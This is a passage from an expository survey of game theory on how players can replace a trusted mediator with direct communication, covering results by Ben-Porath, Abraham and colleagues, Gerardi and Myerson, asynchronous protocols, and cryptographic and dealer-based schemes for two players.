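With three players, a receiver who gets conflicting messages from the other two has no majority to follow. Ben-Porath (2003), in *Cheap talk in games with incomplete information*, proposed a credible punishment for this case. His theorem requires the game to have an equilibrium without communication in which every type of every player expects a lower payoff than under the mediator's plan. The players threaten to switch to this equilibrium if they detect cheating. The threat is credible because each player's action in the equilibrium is a best reply to the others'. The players don't need to know who cheated, because the switch makes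 everyone worse off.

A protocol can also work without a witness. *Correlation with Forwarding* describes Ben-Porath's 1998 protocol, which uses random audits when there are fewer than four players. At random, whether or not anyone has cheated, the players publicly reveal all their past private messages. If the messages expose a deviation, the punishment follows. If not, the players restart the protocol, because the messages are no longer private.

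Ben-Porath claimed in a 2003 theorem that three or more players could reproduce any suitable plan in a sequential equilibrium, if the game has full support and the plan's probabilities are rational numbers. His protocol used private messages and public announcements over a bounded number of rounds. Abraham and colleagues showed that no bounded protocol can work for every three-player game, even when a punishment is available.

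### Why the last round is a problem

Their proof uses a game in which three players hold shares of a secret, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Any two shares reveal it. Each player has to name the secret and would like the others to get it wrong:

| What happens | Player's payoff |
|---|---|
| **Everyone is right** | 1 |
| **The player is right and someone else is wrong** | 2 |
| **The player is wrong** | −3 |

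A mediator can collect the shares and tell everyone the secret, so that each player earns 1. If the shares don't lie on a line, it tells everyone 0. A player who lied about her share then has to guess the secret while the others name 0. If she names 1, she earns 2 or −3 with equal probability, for an average of −1/2. If she names 0, she earns 1 or −3, for an average of −1. Both averages are lower than the 1 she earns by telling the truth.

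Without the mediator, players can threaten to name 0 whenever they notice a lie. This deters a player who doesn't know the secret, but it rewards one who does, because she names the secret correctly and earns 1 if it is 0 and 2 if it is 1.

Suppose the conversation always ends within a fixed number of rounds. The players can reproduce the mediator's plan exactly only if they all know the secret by then. Let round $b$ be the earliest round by the end of which all three players always know it. When round $b$ begins, at least one player, say player 1, sometimes still doesn't know the secret. In that case, what he has heard so far fits both 0 and 1, and he depends on what players 2 and 3 tell him in round $b$.

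Player 3 can lie in round $b$ without risk. The players send that round's messages simultaneously, so she will learn the secret at the end of the round whatever she says. She can therefore start talking as if she had different information, chosen so that her messages fit the opposite secret. If player 2's messages point to 0 and player 3's point to 1, player 1 can't tell whether the secret is 0 and player 3 is lying, or the secret is 1 and player 2 is lying, so he can't always be right in both cases. The protocol is therefore not an equilibrium, because at least one of the other two players can sometimes earn 2 by lying this way, while never earning less than 1.

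### Hiding the last round

Three players can get around this by making the length of the conversation random. In a simple version, they receive fresh shares in every round. These are shares of the real secret with probability one half, and otherwise shares of a meaningless number. The players learn which only after announcing their shares, and they go on to another round if the number was meaningless. The argument doesn't depend on how the players create these shares.

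If a player announces a false share, the others see that the shares don't lie on a line, so they name 0. If the round was real, the liar knows the secret and earns 1.5 on average. If it wasn't, she has learned nothing and earns at most −1/2. Lying therefore gets her at most (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5 on average, while honesty gets her 1.

When the players are honest, a conversation of this kind takes two rounds on average, but they can't set a maximum number of rounds. If they agreed that the tenth round would be real whenever the first nine were not, a player who reached it could lie and earn 1.5.

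Here the number of meaningless rounds depends on how tempting it is to lie. Abraham and colleagues state the stronger result that whenever three players have a suitable punishment, they can reproduce the mediator's plan exactly in a conversation whose expected length doesn't depend on their payoffs.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that Ben-Porath's theorem is correct, although his proof is not. But their result is for Nash equilibrium, while he claimed sequential equilibrium, so it doesn't fully establish his claim for three players. Ben-Porath later amended the proof in *Correction to "Cheap talk....", JET, 108, 2003*. According to Geffner and Halpern, the amendment is minor and makes the proof work for four or more players.

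### Three players without a punishment

Bárány gave an example of a three-player game without types in which the players can't reproduce one of the mediator's plans using a finite set of messages. Forges replied that they can in that game if they have a continuum of messages. In *Communication, correlation and cheap-talk in games with public information*, Heller, Solan and Tomala show that three players are enough to obtain every communication equilibrium payoff in games, including repeated ones, where all players always have the same information.

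When players have only private channels and no punishment, the limits are stricter. Abraham and colleagues prove that in some three-player games, for a small enough epsilon, every protocol that reproduces the mediator's plan lets some player gain more than epsilon by deviating. Their proof uses limits that computer scientists had found on reaching agreement over private channels.

Public announcements remove this obstacle. With them, three players can epsilon-implement any plan for every positive epsilon without a punishment, though they may still have a tiny incentive to cheat. The expected length of the conversation doesn't depend on their payoffs or on epsilon. The players need a punishment only if the plan has to be an exact equilibrium.

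### When some combinations of types are impossible

Gerardi's theorem and Ben-Porath's both assume full support, meaning that every combination of players' types has positive probability. Many games don't meet this condition. For example, if two players have seen the same document, combinations of types in which they saw different things can't occur.

Gerardi and Myerson use a small example to show what can go wrong. An adviser has type p or q, and a decision maker has type s or t. The combination of q and t never occurs, and the other three are equally likely. Only the decision maker acts. The payoffs (the adviser's first) are:

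| Types | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **p and s** | 0, 1 | 0, −1 | 2, 0 |
| **q and s** | 0, 0 | 0, −1 | 1, 1 |
| **p and t** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

The decision maker wants x in the first row, z in the second and y in the third, which would always give her a payoff of 1. A mediator can recommend this if the adviser reports honestly. An adviser of type p is tempted to claim to be q, because when the decision maker is type s, the mediator would then recommend z and he would get 2 instead of 0. But if she is type t, the mediator receives the impossible combination of q and t. Suppose it then recommends x, which gives the adviser −1 instead of 1. Lying gives him (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 on average and honesty gives him (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, so he has no reason to lie.

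This plan is a communication equilibrium, but it depends on a decision maker of type t obeying a recommendation of x. She knows that the adviser must be type p, in which case x gives her −1 and y gives her 1, so she would play y. A lying adviser would then average (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, and the plan fails. Gerardi and Myerson show that if the players are sequentially rational, no form of communication can achieve anything in this game that the players couldn't achieve without it.

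An action like x for type t is *dominated*, meaning that some other action is better for her whatever the others do. Nobody will obey a recommendation to play a dominated action, or one that makes sense only if someone else might play a dominated action, and so on. Myerson called all of these actions *codominated* and proved that a communication equilibrium meets the stricter standard exactly when it never uses them. Gerardi and Myerson note that the remaining plans still satisfy linear conditions, so finding the best one is still a linear programme.

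A mediator may also have to ask for more than types. In another of Gerardi and Myerson's examples, the mediator responds to an impossible combination by tossing a coin to choose between two recommendations. The decision maker would follow one only if she thought the adviser had at least a 2/3 chance of being a certain type, and the other only if the chance was at most 1/3. Because the coin alone determines which recommendation she receives, she must have the same belief after either one, so she will disobey at least one of them.

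The mediator can solve this by letting the adviser send two extra messages, each of which leads to one of the recommendations. The adviser sends neither in equilibrium. But if one type of adviser is more likely to send the first by mistake and another type is more likely to send the second, the decision maker can assign a probability of 3/4 after one recommendation and 1/4 after the other, which makes her willing to obey both.

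In Myerson's proof, the mediator can make occasional mistakes, so players can attribute an unexpected recommendation to a mistake. Gerardi and Myerson assume a mediator that never makes mistakes, and find that this makes no difference with three or more players. Each player reports her type and a number, which is normally 1. The mediator departs from the plan only if at least two players report larger numbers. No player can cause this alone, but a player who hears an unexpected recommendation can believe that two others reported larger numbers by mistake. With two players, this explanation isn't available, and some plans that satisfy Myerson's condition can't be carried out.

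Gerardi and Myerson add that, under weak conditions, players can also carry out the surviving plans without a mediator, using methods similar to those in this section. So even without full support, direct talk can replace a mediator, but only for plans that don't depend on recommendations nobody would follow.

### What each result requires

The results below assume that only one player deviates at a time. Those based on permutations also require the plan's probabilities to be rational, or the plan to be a mixture of equilibria with rational probabilities.

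| Result | Players | Equilibrium | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bárány** | 4 or more | Nash | No types; players can verify past messages |
| **Forges** | 4 or more | Nash | Players can verify past messages |
| **Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson** | 4 or more | Nash | Private channels |
| **Gerardi** | 5 or more | Sequential | Full support, or a plan whose recommendations honest players would always obey |
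| **Ben-Porath, as corrected** | 4 or more | Sequential | Full support; public announcements; an equilibrium that is worse for everyone |
| **Geffner and Halpern** | 4 or more | Sequential | The plan is a sequential equilibrium with a mediator |
| **Laclau and colleagues** | 4 | Sequential | Public announcements; honest players would always obey the plan's recommendations |
| **Abraham and colleagues, exact** | 3 or more | Nash | A punishment; no fixed limit on rounds |
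| **Abraham and colleagues, approximate** | 3 or more | Nash, to within epsilon | Public announcements |

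## Coalitions, faulty players and delayed messages

The protocols in the previous section can withstand one cheat, but two who cooperate can defeat them. The four firms in the secret-sharing example held the shares 3, 9, 4 and 10, which encoded a total cost of 8. If firms 3 and 4 compare their shares, they learn the total and the other two shares. They can then announce 5 and 6, which lie on the line $2+z$ with firm 1's true share of 3. Three of the four announced shares now fit this line, so firm 1 concludes that firm 2 is lying and that the total is 2.

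### Colluding players and unpredictable players

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) gives an example of a plan that no individual can profitably disrupt but any pair can. Each player picks 0 or 1. If everyone picks 0, each gets 1. If exactly two players pick 1, those two get 2 each and the rest get nothing. Otherwise, everyone gets nothing. Everyone picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches alone loses 1, but two players who switch together gain 1 each.

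An equilibrium is *k-resilient* if no coalition of up to $k$ players can make all its members better off by deviating together. Every Nash equilibrium is 1-resilient, but the one in Halpern's example is not 2-resilient. Abraham and colleagues also use a stricter version, in which a coalition can't make even one of its members better off. The stricter version also guards against a person who has hijacked several computers on a network, or who gains enough from the deviation to pay the others to help.

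Coalition members can also pool what they know. If one player knows how a coin has landed and another can bet on it, each may gain nothing by deviating alone, but together they can win the bet. The definition therefore assumes that coalition members can talk privately, even in the game with a mediator. We can't expect direct talk to protect a plan that a coalition could defeat even with the mediator.

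Resilience limits what deviators can gain, but not how much they can harm others. In another of Halpern's examples, agents are bargaining, and each gets 2 if they all stay. If some leave, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get nothing. No coalition gains by leaving, so staying is $k$-resilient for every $k$. Yet if a single agent leaves for his own reasons, everyone else gets nothing.

Players may act against their apparent interests because their computers are faulty or because the designer has misjudged what they want. Halpern mentions Gnutella, a file-sharing network whose users had no obvious reason to share files. Almost 70% of them shared none, but the top 1% of hosts provided nearly half of the responses. Those hosts may have enjoyed supplying music to everyone else.

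An equilibrium is *t-immune* if players who follow the plan are never worse off when up to $t$ others deviate in any way. It is *(k,t)-robust* if it is $t$-immune and no coalition of up to $k$ players can profit by deviating, even with the help of $t$ others. The designer knows what incentives the $k$ players respond to, but not what the $t$ players want. Many games have no such equilibrium without a mediator.

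### How many players are enough

A 2006 paper by Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern gave conditions under which direct talk can replace a mediator in a $(k,t)$-robust equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues improved some of these conditions in 2008 and proved limits that essentially match them. If a group is too small for a row of the table, at least one game has a plan that the players can't reproduce with the tools in that row, though they may be able to reproduce plans in other games.

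| Number of players | Minimum for k = 2, t = 1 | What they need besides private channels | Replacement | Length of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **More than 3k + 3t** | 10 | Nothing | Exact | Fixed limit that doesn't depend on payoffs |
| **More than 2k + 3t** | 8 | A punishment and known payoffs | Exact | No fixed limit; the average doesn't depend on payoffs |
| **More than 2k + 2t** | 7 | Public announcements | Within epsilon | Average doesn't depend on payoffs or epsilon |
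| **More than k + 3t** | 6 | Cryptography | Within epsilon | Average can depend on payoffs and epsilon |
| **More than k + t** | 4 | Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure | Within epsilon | Average can depend on payoffs and epsilon |

The punishment must leave every player worse off than the plan does, even if $k+t$ players refuse to carry it out. Cryptography here means that players have limited computing power and can rely on certain problems being too hard to solve. A public-key infrastructure is a trusted directory of keys that lets anyone check who signed a message.

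Suppose there are ten players, of whom two may collude for gain and one may do anything. All five lines apply, and the top one gives the best result. To hide a value from any three players, its owner places it on a curve of the form $c_0+c_1z+c_2z^2+c_3z^3$ instead of a straight line. Three shares then reveal nothing about the value, and four determine the curve. Two different such curves share at most three points.

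If three of the ten players announce false shares, the true curve still passes through the other seven points. Any other curve passes through at most six points, the three false ones and three true ones. The honest players can therefore identify the true curve, whatever anyone's payoffs are. With nine players this no longer works, because the true curve and a false one might each pass through six points.

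Eight or nine players can still reproduce the plan exactly if they have a punishment. But the player with unknown aims may not mind being punished, so he must not be able to trigger the punishment alone. The players therefore tolerate one false share and punish if there are more. Eight players accept a curve only if it passes through at least seven of the eight points. A false curve passes through at most six, so three liars can stop the plan but can't get a false result accepted. The players must also hide which round is the real one, as in the previous section's three-player game.

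With seven players, the rule would have to accept a curve through six points, and that curve might be false. If the players can make public announcements, they can instead attach a check to each share, as in a protocol that Tal Rabin and Michael Ben-Or published in 1989. Suppose one player holds the share 4 and the tag 5, and another holds the numbers 2 and 3. The second player checks that the share plus 2 times the tag leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11. Here 4 + 2 × 5 = 14, which leaves 3.

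A player who wants to announce 7 instead of 4 needs a new tag that passes the check. The right tag is 9, but he can't work this out without knowing the other player's 2, which could have been any number from 1 to 10, so he has one chance in ten of guessing correctly. Dividing by a larger prime number makes his chance as small as the players like, but never zero, so the replacement is only approximate. Once the players can recognise false shares, the four honest players out of seven have just enough true shares to recover the curve. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether some other method could make the replacement exact in this case.

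With six players, the three honest ones no longer hold enough shares to finish without the others, so the other three could learn the result and then stop talking. The cryptographic protocols limit this advantage by releasing the result gradually. Whenever one player can name the result with some probability, the others can name it with a probability at most epsilon lower. A smaller epsilon requires a longer conversation, unless the players have a punishment.

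Six players can set up the directory of keys among themselves, while four or five need someone they trust to provide it. The introduction to the 2008 paper says that six players don't need a punishment, but the corresponding theorem assumes one.

### Why nine players are not always enough

Abraham and colleagues prove several of these limits by showing that a replacement for the mediator would solve a version of *Byzantine agreement*, a problem in which the honest participants must reach the same decision even though others may be traitors. In Halpern's version, a general orders his soldiers to attack or retreat. The loyal soldiers must all do the same thing, and if the general is loyal, they must do what he ordered. This is easy with a mediator, because the general can send it his order and it can forward the order to everyone.

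In the version relevant here, nine players form three teams of three, A, B and C, and each team privately learns a random bit, 0 or 1. Each player then either names a bit or declares herself a saboteur. The outcome is good if at least six players name the same bit and at least one of them holds it. In a good outcome, everyone who names that bit gets 1 and everyone else gets 0. In a bad outcome, saboteurs get 16 and everyone else gets 0.

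The players report their bits to the mediator, which tells everyone which bit the majority reported. Three deviators can't stop the other six from naming that bit, so they gain nothing by declaring themselves saboteurs. Without the mediator, a protocol would have to make six honest players agree on a bit that at least one of them holds, whatever the other three do. If three saboteurs could make the protocol fail even one time in six, their average payoff would be 16/6, or about 2.67, instead of 1.

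To see why no protocol can always succeed, treat each team as a single participant. Make two copies of each, one holding 0 and one holding 1, and seat the six copies in a ring:

A0 – B0 – C0 – A1 – B1 – C1 – (back to A0)

Each copy follows the protocol and talks only to its two neighbours. Since these neighbours come from the two other teams, each copy sees what it could see in an ordinary conversation among three teams. Now consider three neighbouring pairs:

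- **B0 and C0** both hold 0. Their conversation looks just as it would if they were the honest teams and team A were imitating the rest of the ring. They must therefore name 0.
- **A1 and B1** both hold 1, and team C could be imitating the rest of the ring. They must name 1.
- **C0 and A1** could be honest teams facing saboteurs from team B, so they must name the same bit.

These requirements contradict each other, because C0 has to name 0 and A1 has to name 1. The protocol must therefore fail for at least one pair, and the remaining team can cause that failure in the real game by simulating the rest of the ring. Randomized protocols have the same problem. Abraham and colleagues rely on a result that, for any protocol, some team can make agreement fail at least one time in six when the bits are random. That team then gains more than 1 on average, so the plan isn't even an approximate equilibrium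 for any epsilon below 1.

The same argument applies whenever the players can form three teams of at most $k+t$ players each, that is, when there are at most $3k+3t$ players. It also helps explain the other lines of the table. Team B deceives A and C by telling them different stories, which it can't do in a public announcement. It also makes up messages it claims to have received from the others, which it can't do if they sign their messages.

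A punishment helps because players who detect more than $t$ deviators can all carry it out instead of agreeing on a bit. If there are $t$ or fewer deviators, the players still have to agree. In the ring, one of the three teams can therefore have at most $t$ members while the others can each have $k+t$, which gives the limit of $2k+3t$.

Even with a punishment, nine players don't have a protocol that works for all payoffs. Abraham and colleagues prove that saboteurs have some chance of defeating any agreement protocol with a finite average length. A designer who doesn't know the players' payoffs can't rule out that the saboteurs would gain enough from a failure to justify the risk.

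### Without a common clock

So far the players have talked in rounds, so everyone notices when somebody stays silent. On the internet, messages can arrive late, and the others can't tell a silent player from a slow one. Computer scientists model this *asynchronous* setting with a scheduler that decides when each message arrives and when each player can act. The scheduler can delay a message for any length of time but must eventually deliver it.

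Players may gain by waiting to see what others do. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* discusses an auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are 100 and 60, the winner pays 60. A seller who sees both bids first can add a fake bid of 99 and collect 99. If all bids had to arrive at the same time, she would have to guess the other bids.

Because it is hard to say how likely each possible delay is, Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2018), in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk*, require a plan to be an equilibrium whatever the scheduler does. This rules out some simple plans. For example, a mediator might give a prize to the player whose message arrives first. If the scheduler favoured anyone who sent two messages, each player would gain by sending a second one. More generally, no player's expected payoff in equilibrium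 can depend on the schedule, because a player might be able to signal to the scheduler which schedule he prefers.

The group also has to be larger. With $k=2$ and $t=1$, up to three players may never reply, so the others can't wait for everyone to confirm receiving their shares of a secret. A group of 12 has to carry on after nine confirmations. Three of those nine may be cheats who later announce false shares, and the three who haven't replied may be honest players who got nothing from a dishonest owner of the secret. Only six true shares are then certain to arrive, and a false curve can also pass through six points.

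With 13 players, at least seven true shares will arrive, and a false curve still passes through at most six points. The same calculation for any $k$ and $t$ gives a requirement of more than $4k+4t$ players, compared with $3k+3t$ when they talk in rounds. Ran Canetti, Ben-Or and Goldreich had found the corresponding result for secure computation in 1993. Abraham and colleagues extended it to robust equilibria and showed how players can manage with smaller groups:

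| Number of players | Minimum for k = 2, t = 1 | What they need besides private channels | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **More than 4k + 4t** | 13 | Nothing | Exact |
| **More than 3k + 4t** | 11 | Known payoffs and a punishment that works against k + t players | Exact |
| **More than 3k + 3t** | 10 | A known limit on the size of payoffs | Within epsilon |
| **More than 2k + 3t** | 8 | Known payoffs and a punishment that works against 2k + 2t players | Within epsilon |

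The last line is more restrictive than it looks, because with only eight players, two of them must be able to punish the other six. The lines with a punishment also assume that the mediator sends a limited number of messages and tells each player when it has finished.

Geffner and Halpern (2021), in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems*, proved that exact replacement is impossible in some games with $4k+4t$ players or fewer. To derive this from the limits on secure computation, they first had to deal with the fact that a protocol can be secure against a coalition of exactly $t$ players without being secure against a smaller one. For example, suppose a computation gives the players enough information for any $t$ of them to work out everyone's secrets, and the protocol then has them announce those secrets. A coalition of $t$ learns nothing new from the announcements,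 but a smaller coalition learns something it wasn't supposed to.

Coalitions also complicate sequential equilibrium. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* extends the paranoid beliefs of the previous section to coalitions, whose members believe that others have lied only to them. But a coalition that receives several strange messages might suspect that a single earlier lie misled several honest players, since one lie is more likely than many. The proof avoids this by having players consider early lies far less likely than later ones. With these beliefs, more than $3k$ players can reproduce any $k$-resilient sequential equilibrium if they talk in rounds, and more than $4k$ can do so without a clock. Protection against a single deviator therefore requires at least four players if they talk in rounds and five if they have no clock.

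Without a clock, even a mediator can achieve less, because it can't tell whether a player is withholding his type or his report is late. If it waited for every report, one silent player could delay the plan forever. If it doesn't wait, some honest players' types may not affect the result. The inequalities that define a communication equilibrium are written for the case where everyone reports, so they no longer describe exactly what a mediator can achieve. If there is a suitable equilibrium that is worse for everyone, the players can restore the incentive to report by playing it when somebody stays silent.

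### When the talk never ends

A player waiting for a message from a cheating player may wait forever. Players can also keep exchanging messages without ever reaching a decision. The payoffs depend on everyone's actions, so the theory needs a rule that assigns an action in the original game to any player who never chooses one.

If the talk never ends, the rules can give each player a default move. Aumann and Hart instead let players leave something like a will, with instructions that depend on everything they have heard, for an executor to carry out. Abraham and colleagues consider wills reasonable when somebody can act as executor. In a version of Byzantine agreement, they think it more natural that a soldier whom a traitor has prevented from deciding doesn't get to decide afterwards.

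The choice between wills and default moves matters when the players rely on punishment. With wills, each honest player can leave instructions to punish if an expected message never arrives, which gives a player tempted to cheat a reason to send it. With default moves, a punishment helps only if the default moves are the punishment.

With wills, if some honest players finish the conversation and follow the plan while others are still waiting, too few may be left to punish the cheat. The protocols therefore ensure that either all the honest players finish or none do. In practice, an executor can't wait forever to see whether a message arrives, so he would need a deadline, which would bring back a kind of clock.

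### What the players still have to trust

All these protocols assume that every pair of players has a private channel, where nobody else can intercept or alter messages and the recipient knows who sent each one. Even in the asynchronous setting, they assume that messages between honest players eventually arrive. Abraham and colleagues suggest future work on networks where some players can't talk to each other directly.

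The designer must also choose $k$ and $t$ in advance, which can be difficult online because one person may control several identities. Ten accounts that belong to four people may not meet the requirement for ten players if one person controls more than three of the accounts.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their protocols still require trust, though not in a mediator. Three companies that want to negotiate could hire an auditing firm as their mediator. On the internet, the groups that want to work together keep changing and may not have time to find a firm that all their members trust. Abraham and colleagues suggest that these groups may find it easier to trust private channels and a directory of keys.

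## Substitutes for the missing players

Two players have nobody else to hold a share of a secret, pass on a coded message or confirm what was said. They can make up for this with encryption, private signals received before they talk, or sealed envelopes. All of these let them reach outcomes they can't reach through plain talk, but also require them to trust something new.

### Drawing a plan in encrypted form

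Encryption can hide a message from the person holding it. *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, 2000) shows that this lets two players who start with no private information achieve the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium, as long as neither can break the encryption.

In Chicken, the two drivers have a list of four entries, in which "both swerve" appears twice. They have to pick one entry at random, with each driver learning only his own part.

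This requires a cipher, such as ElGamal, that lets anyone re-scramble an encrypted message without being able to read it. Suppose the drivers do all their arithmetic modulo 11. Driver 1 chooses a secret key of 3 and publishes 2³ = 8. To encrypt the number 5, he picks a random exponent, say 4, and writes the pair (2⁴, 5 × 8⁴), which is (5, 9). To decrypt it, he raises the first number to the power of his secret key, which gives 5³ = 4, and divides the second number by the result. The answer is 5, because 4 × 5 = 20, which is 9 modulo 11.

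Driver 2 can re-scramble this pair without knowing the key. He picks another exponent, say 2, and multiplies the two numbers by 2² = 4 and 8² = 9. The new pair, (9, 4), looks unrelated to the old one but also decrypts to 5. Anyone could find the secret key in this example by trial and error, but real keys are so long that no known method could find them in a reasonable time.

The drivers then proceed as follows:

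1. Driver 1 shuffles the four entries, encrypts the two drivers' parts of each entry separately, and sends the encrypted list to driver 2.
2. Driver 2 picks an entry at random, re-scrambles driver 1's part of it and sends that part back.
3. Driver 1 decrypts it and learns his own action. Because driver 2 has re-scrambled it, he can't tell which entry it came from.
4. Driver 1 reveals driver 2's part of all four entries, together with the random numbers he used to encrypt them. Driver 2 checks these against the encrypted list and reads his part of the entry he picked.

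In the last step, driver 2 sees "swerve" three times and "straight" once, as he knew he would. If his own entry says "swerve", it could be any of the three "swerve" entries, and driver 1 also swerves in two of them. He therefore assigns probability 2/3 to driver 1 swerving, as he would if a mediator had told him to swerve.

Either driver could still cheat. Driver 1 could fill the list with entries in which he goes straight and driver 2 swerves. Driver 2 could encrypt the word "swerve" himself and send that back. Each driver therefore has to give a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that he followed the rules but reveals nothing else.

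One standard way to do this is for driver 1 to make a second encrypted copy of the list, in a new random order. Driver 2 then tosses a coin to decide whether to ask driver 1 to decrypt the copy or to show how to get it from the first list by shuffling and re-scrambling. If the first list is false, driver 1 can't do both, so driver 2 catches him at least half the time. After 40 rounds, each with a new copy, a false list's chance of going undetected is below one in a trillion. Neither answer reveals the order of the first list. Dodis and colleagues fit their whole protocol, including the proofs, into five messages.

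### Why nobody walks out

Driver 1 learns his action before driver 2 does, so he might quit the protocol if he doesn't like that action. Dodis and colleagues have the other player respond by keeping the quitter's payoff as low as possible. In Chicken, driver 2 goes straight, so driver 1 gets at most 2, when he would have averaged 14/3 by obeying the instruction to swerve.

In games without types, a player never gains by walking out. The action he learns is a best reply to what the other player is likely to do, given what he has learned. Obeying therefore earns him at least as much as he could get against an opponent trying to hurt him.

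The threat is credible in Chicken, because one driver going straight while the other swerves is a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the punishment may also hurt the player who carries it out. Dodis and colleagues acknowledge this but say that credible threats are enough for the correlated equilibria they consider interesting.

The equilibrium is only approximate, because a player might guess the secret key. Dodis and colleagues call it a *computational Nash equilibrium*. Players may use only programs whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. A player can still gain by deviating, but as the key gets longer, that gain shrinks faster than the inverse of any fixed power of the key length.

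This definition limits how much the players can compute, but computing within that limit doesn't reduce their payoffs. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (Halpern and Pass, 2008) studies players who care about the effort. If checking a proof takes any effort and driver 1 always follows the rules, driver 2 would rather skip the check, which would let driver 1 cheat.

Halpern and Pass show that a protocol that replaces the mediator in essentially every game with costly computation must meet a variant of the security standard that cryptographers already use. Knowing what the players want therefore lets designers leave out fewer of the proofs than Dodis and colleagues had hoped. A designer can use a simpler protocol only by making assumptions about the players, for example that they don't want to be caught cheating.

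### Encryption when the players have types

Urbano and Vila (2002), in *Computational Complexity and Communication*, also used cryptography to reach correlated equilibria in two-player games. They extended their result to players with types in *Computationally restricted unmediated talk under incomplete information* (2004). They claimed that two players who talk in two phases can reach the payoffs of any communication equilibrium if the game is defined by rational numbers. In an earlier version, *Unmediated Talk Under Incomplete Information*, the first phase takes place before the players learn their types. That version suggests bargaining between a buyer and a seller as an application.

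Abraham and colleagues object to these conversations because their length doesn't depend on the payoffs. They prove that in some two-player games the length must depend on the payoffs, even if the players can use cryptography, public announcements and a punishment.

A made-up game shows why payoffs matter. Two players each hold a share of a secret, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each has to name the secret. If both are right, each gets 1. If only one is right, that player gets $W$. Any player who is wrong loses $W$. Each share comes with a tag that lets the other player recognise a false share.

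Suppose the players hide the real round among meaningless ones, as in the three-player secret-sharing game, and each round is real with probability $z$. If one of them cheats, the other names 0. The cheat then averages at most 0 if the round was meaningless and $(1+W)/2$ if it was real. Honesty earns him 1, so he won't cheat if

$$z\cdot\frac{1+W}{2}\le 1.$$

If $W$ is 3, half the rounds can be real, so the conversation lasts two rounds on average. If $W$ is 99, only one round in fifty can be real, so the average is fifty.

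Abraham and colleagues' theorem covers every protocol, including those that reveal the secret gradually. Roughly, if the players go from knowing nothing to knowing the secret in a few rounds, then in some round one of them can get noticeably ahead of the other. If that player gains enough from being the only one who is right, they will cheat then. If the players have no way to punish cheating, the protocol's length must also depend on epsilon.

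Limiting the claim to rational payoffs doesn't answer the objection, since rational numbers can be as large as we like. The objection applies more strongly to the 2004 paper than to the 2002 one, because the game behind the objection is a secret-sharing game, in which the players have private information. When players have no private information, five messages are enough whatever the payoffs, and Abraham and colleagues accept Dodis and colleagues' protocol. Vida and Forges later cited both of Urbano and Vila's papers, as well as Abraham and colleagues, without discussing the objection.

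Abraham and colleagues show that two players with private information can still use cryptography to replace the mediator approximately, but the conversation takes longer when the players have more to gain by cheating.

### Signals before the talk

Two players can do without cryptography if a dealer gives each of them some private information before they talk. In the adviser game, this raises the decision maker's average payoff from 2 with plain talk to 2.5, the same as with a mediator, without the dealer ever hearing from the adviser.

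The dealer gives the decision maker a code in which each action has two of the numbers from 1 to 6, assigned at random. To prepare a card for the adviser, the dealer draws an action for each type, using the mediator's probabilities. The card shows a number for each of these actions, chosen at random from the two in the code. If both draws produce the same action, the card shows both of its numbers, so the two numbers on a card always differ. For example, the players might receive:

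| Decision maker's code | Adviser's card |
|---|---|
| x is 1 or 4 | If you are type a, say 4 |
| y is 2 or 6 | If you are type b, say 2 |
| z is 3 or 5 | |

An adviser of type b says "2", and the decision maker looks it up and plays y.

The adviser learns nothing about the actions from the card, because any two numbers are equally likely to appear on it whatever the dealer has drawn. For him, the number for type a means x with probability 2/3 and y with probability 1/3, and the number for type b means y with probability 2/3 and z with probability 1/3. These are the odds he would face after reporting each type to the mediator. Both types therefore earn 4/3 again by being honest, and neither gains by using the other type's number.

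The adviser could also say a number that isn't on his card, which has no equivalent with the mediator. The code contains two numbers for each action. On average, the card has 2/3 of a number for x, one for y and 1/3 for z, so the other four numbers include 4/3 for x, one for y and 5/3 for z. Each of those four therefore means x with probability 1/3, y with probability 1/4 and z with probability 5/12. Saying one of them would earn type a only 1/4 and type b only 5/6.

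The decision maker learns only what the mediator would have told her. The numbers 2 and 6 both mean y, and the dealer is equally likely to have chosen either of them for either type, so when she hears one, she is as willing to play y as she was with the mediator.

She needs two numbers for each action because the dealer may draw y for both types. If y had only one number, the card would show that number twice in this case, and the adviser would know that it meant y. Type a gets nothing from y, so he would say one of the other numbers, which would be equally likely to mean x or z, and get 1/2 on average.

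Vida and Forges credit Forges (1985) with the general result that suitable signals and a single message are enough to reach every communication equilibrium payoff when only one player has private information and only the other acts. They also describe a device of this kind, in which the adviser sends a check number with his message so that the decision maker can recognise a message the adviser wasn't given.

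The dealer is never told the adviser's type and can hand out the cards before the adviser knows it himself. But the players must still trust the dealer to draw fairly and keep the signals private. If the adviser saw the code, he could choose the action himself, as long as the decision maker suspected nothing. If she saw his card, she could tell his type from the number he said. The dealer could also learn his type by keeping copies of the cards and overhearing the conversation.

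### Hiding the round that counts

If both players have private information and both act, each needs the other to pass on a coded recommendation. A player who received his recommendation first could mislead the other. Vida and Forges prevent this with a dealer who hides which round of talk counts.

Before the talk, the dealer gives each player a private code for announcing his type and a key for reading his own recommendations. For every later round and every pair of announcements, each player also receives a coded recommendation to pass on to the other, and for every round a label. The conversation then goes as follows:

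1. Both players announce their types in code. Neither can read the other's announcement.
2. In each later round, they simultaneously send each other the coded recommendation listed for their announcements, together with the label for that round.
3. They compare labels. If the labels differ, the round was a dummy with meaningless recommendations, and the players go on to the next one. If the labels match, each player decodes his recommendation and follows it.

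The dealer uses the mediator's probabilities to draw the recommendations for the matching round. There is an entry for every pair of announcements, so the dealer doesn't need to know the types.

Each recommendation and label also has a check number. The receiver can tell whether the number is right, but the sender knows the right number only for the message he is supposed to send. If he sends a different message, the receiver almost always notices, stops talking and punishes him. The sender has probably cheated in a dummy round, in which case he has learned nothing that would help him avoid the punishment.

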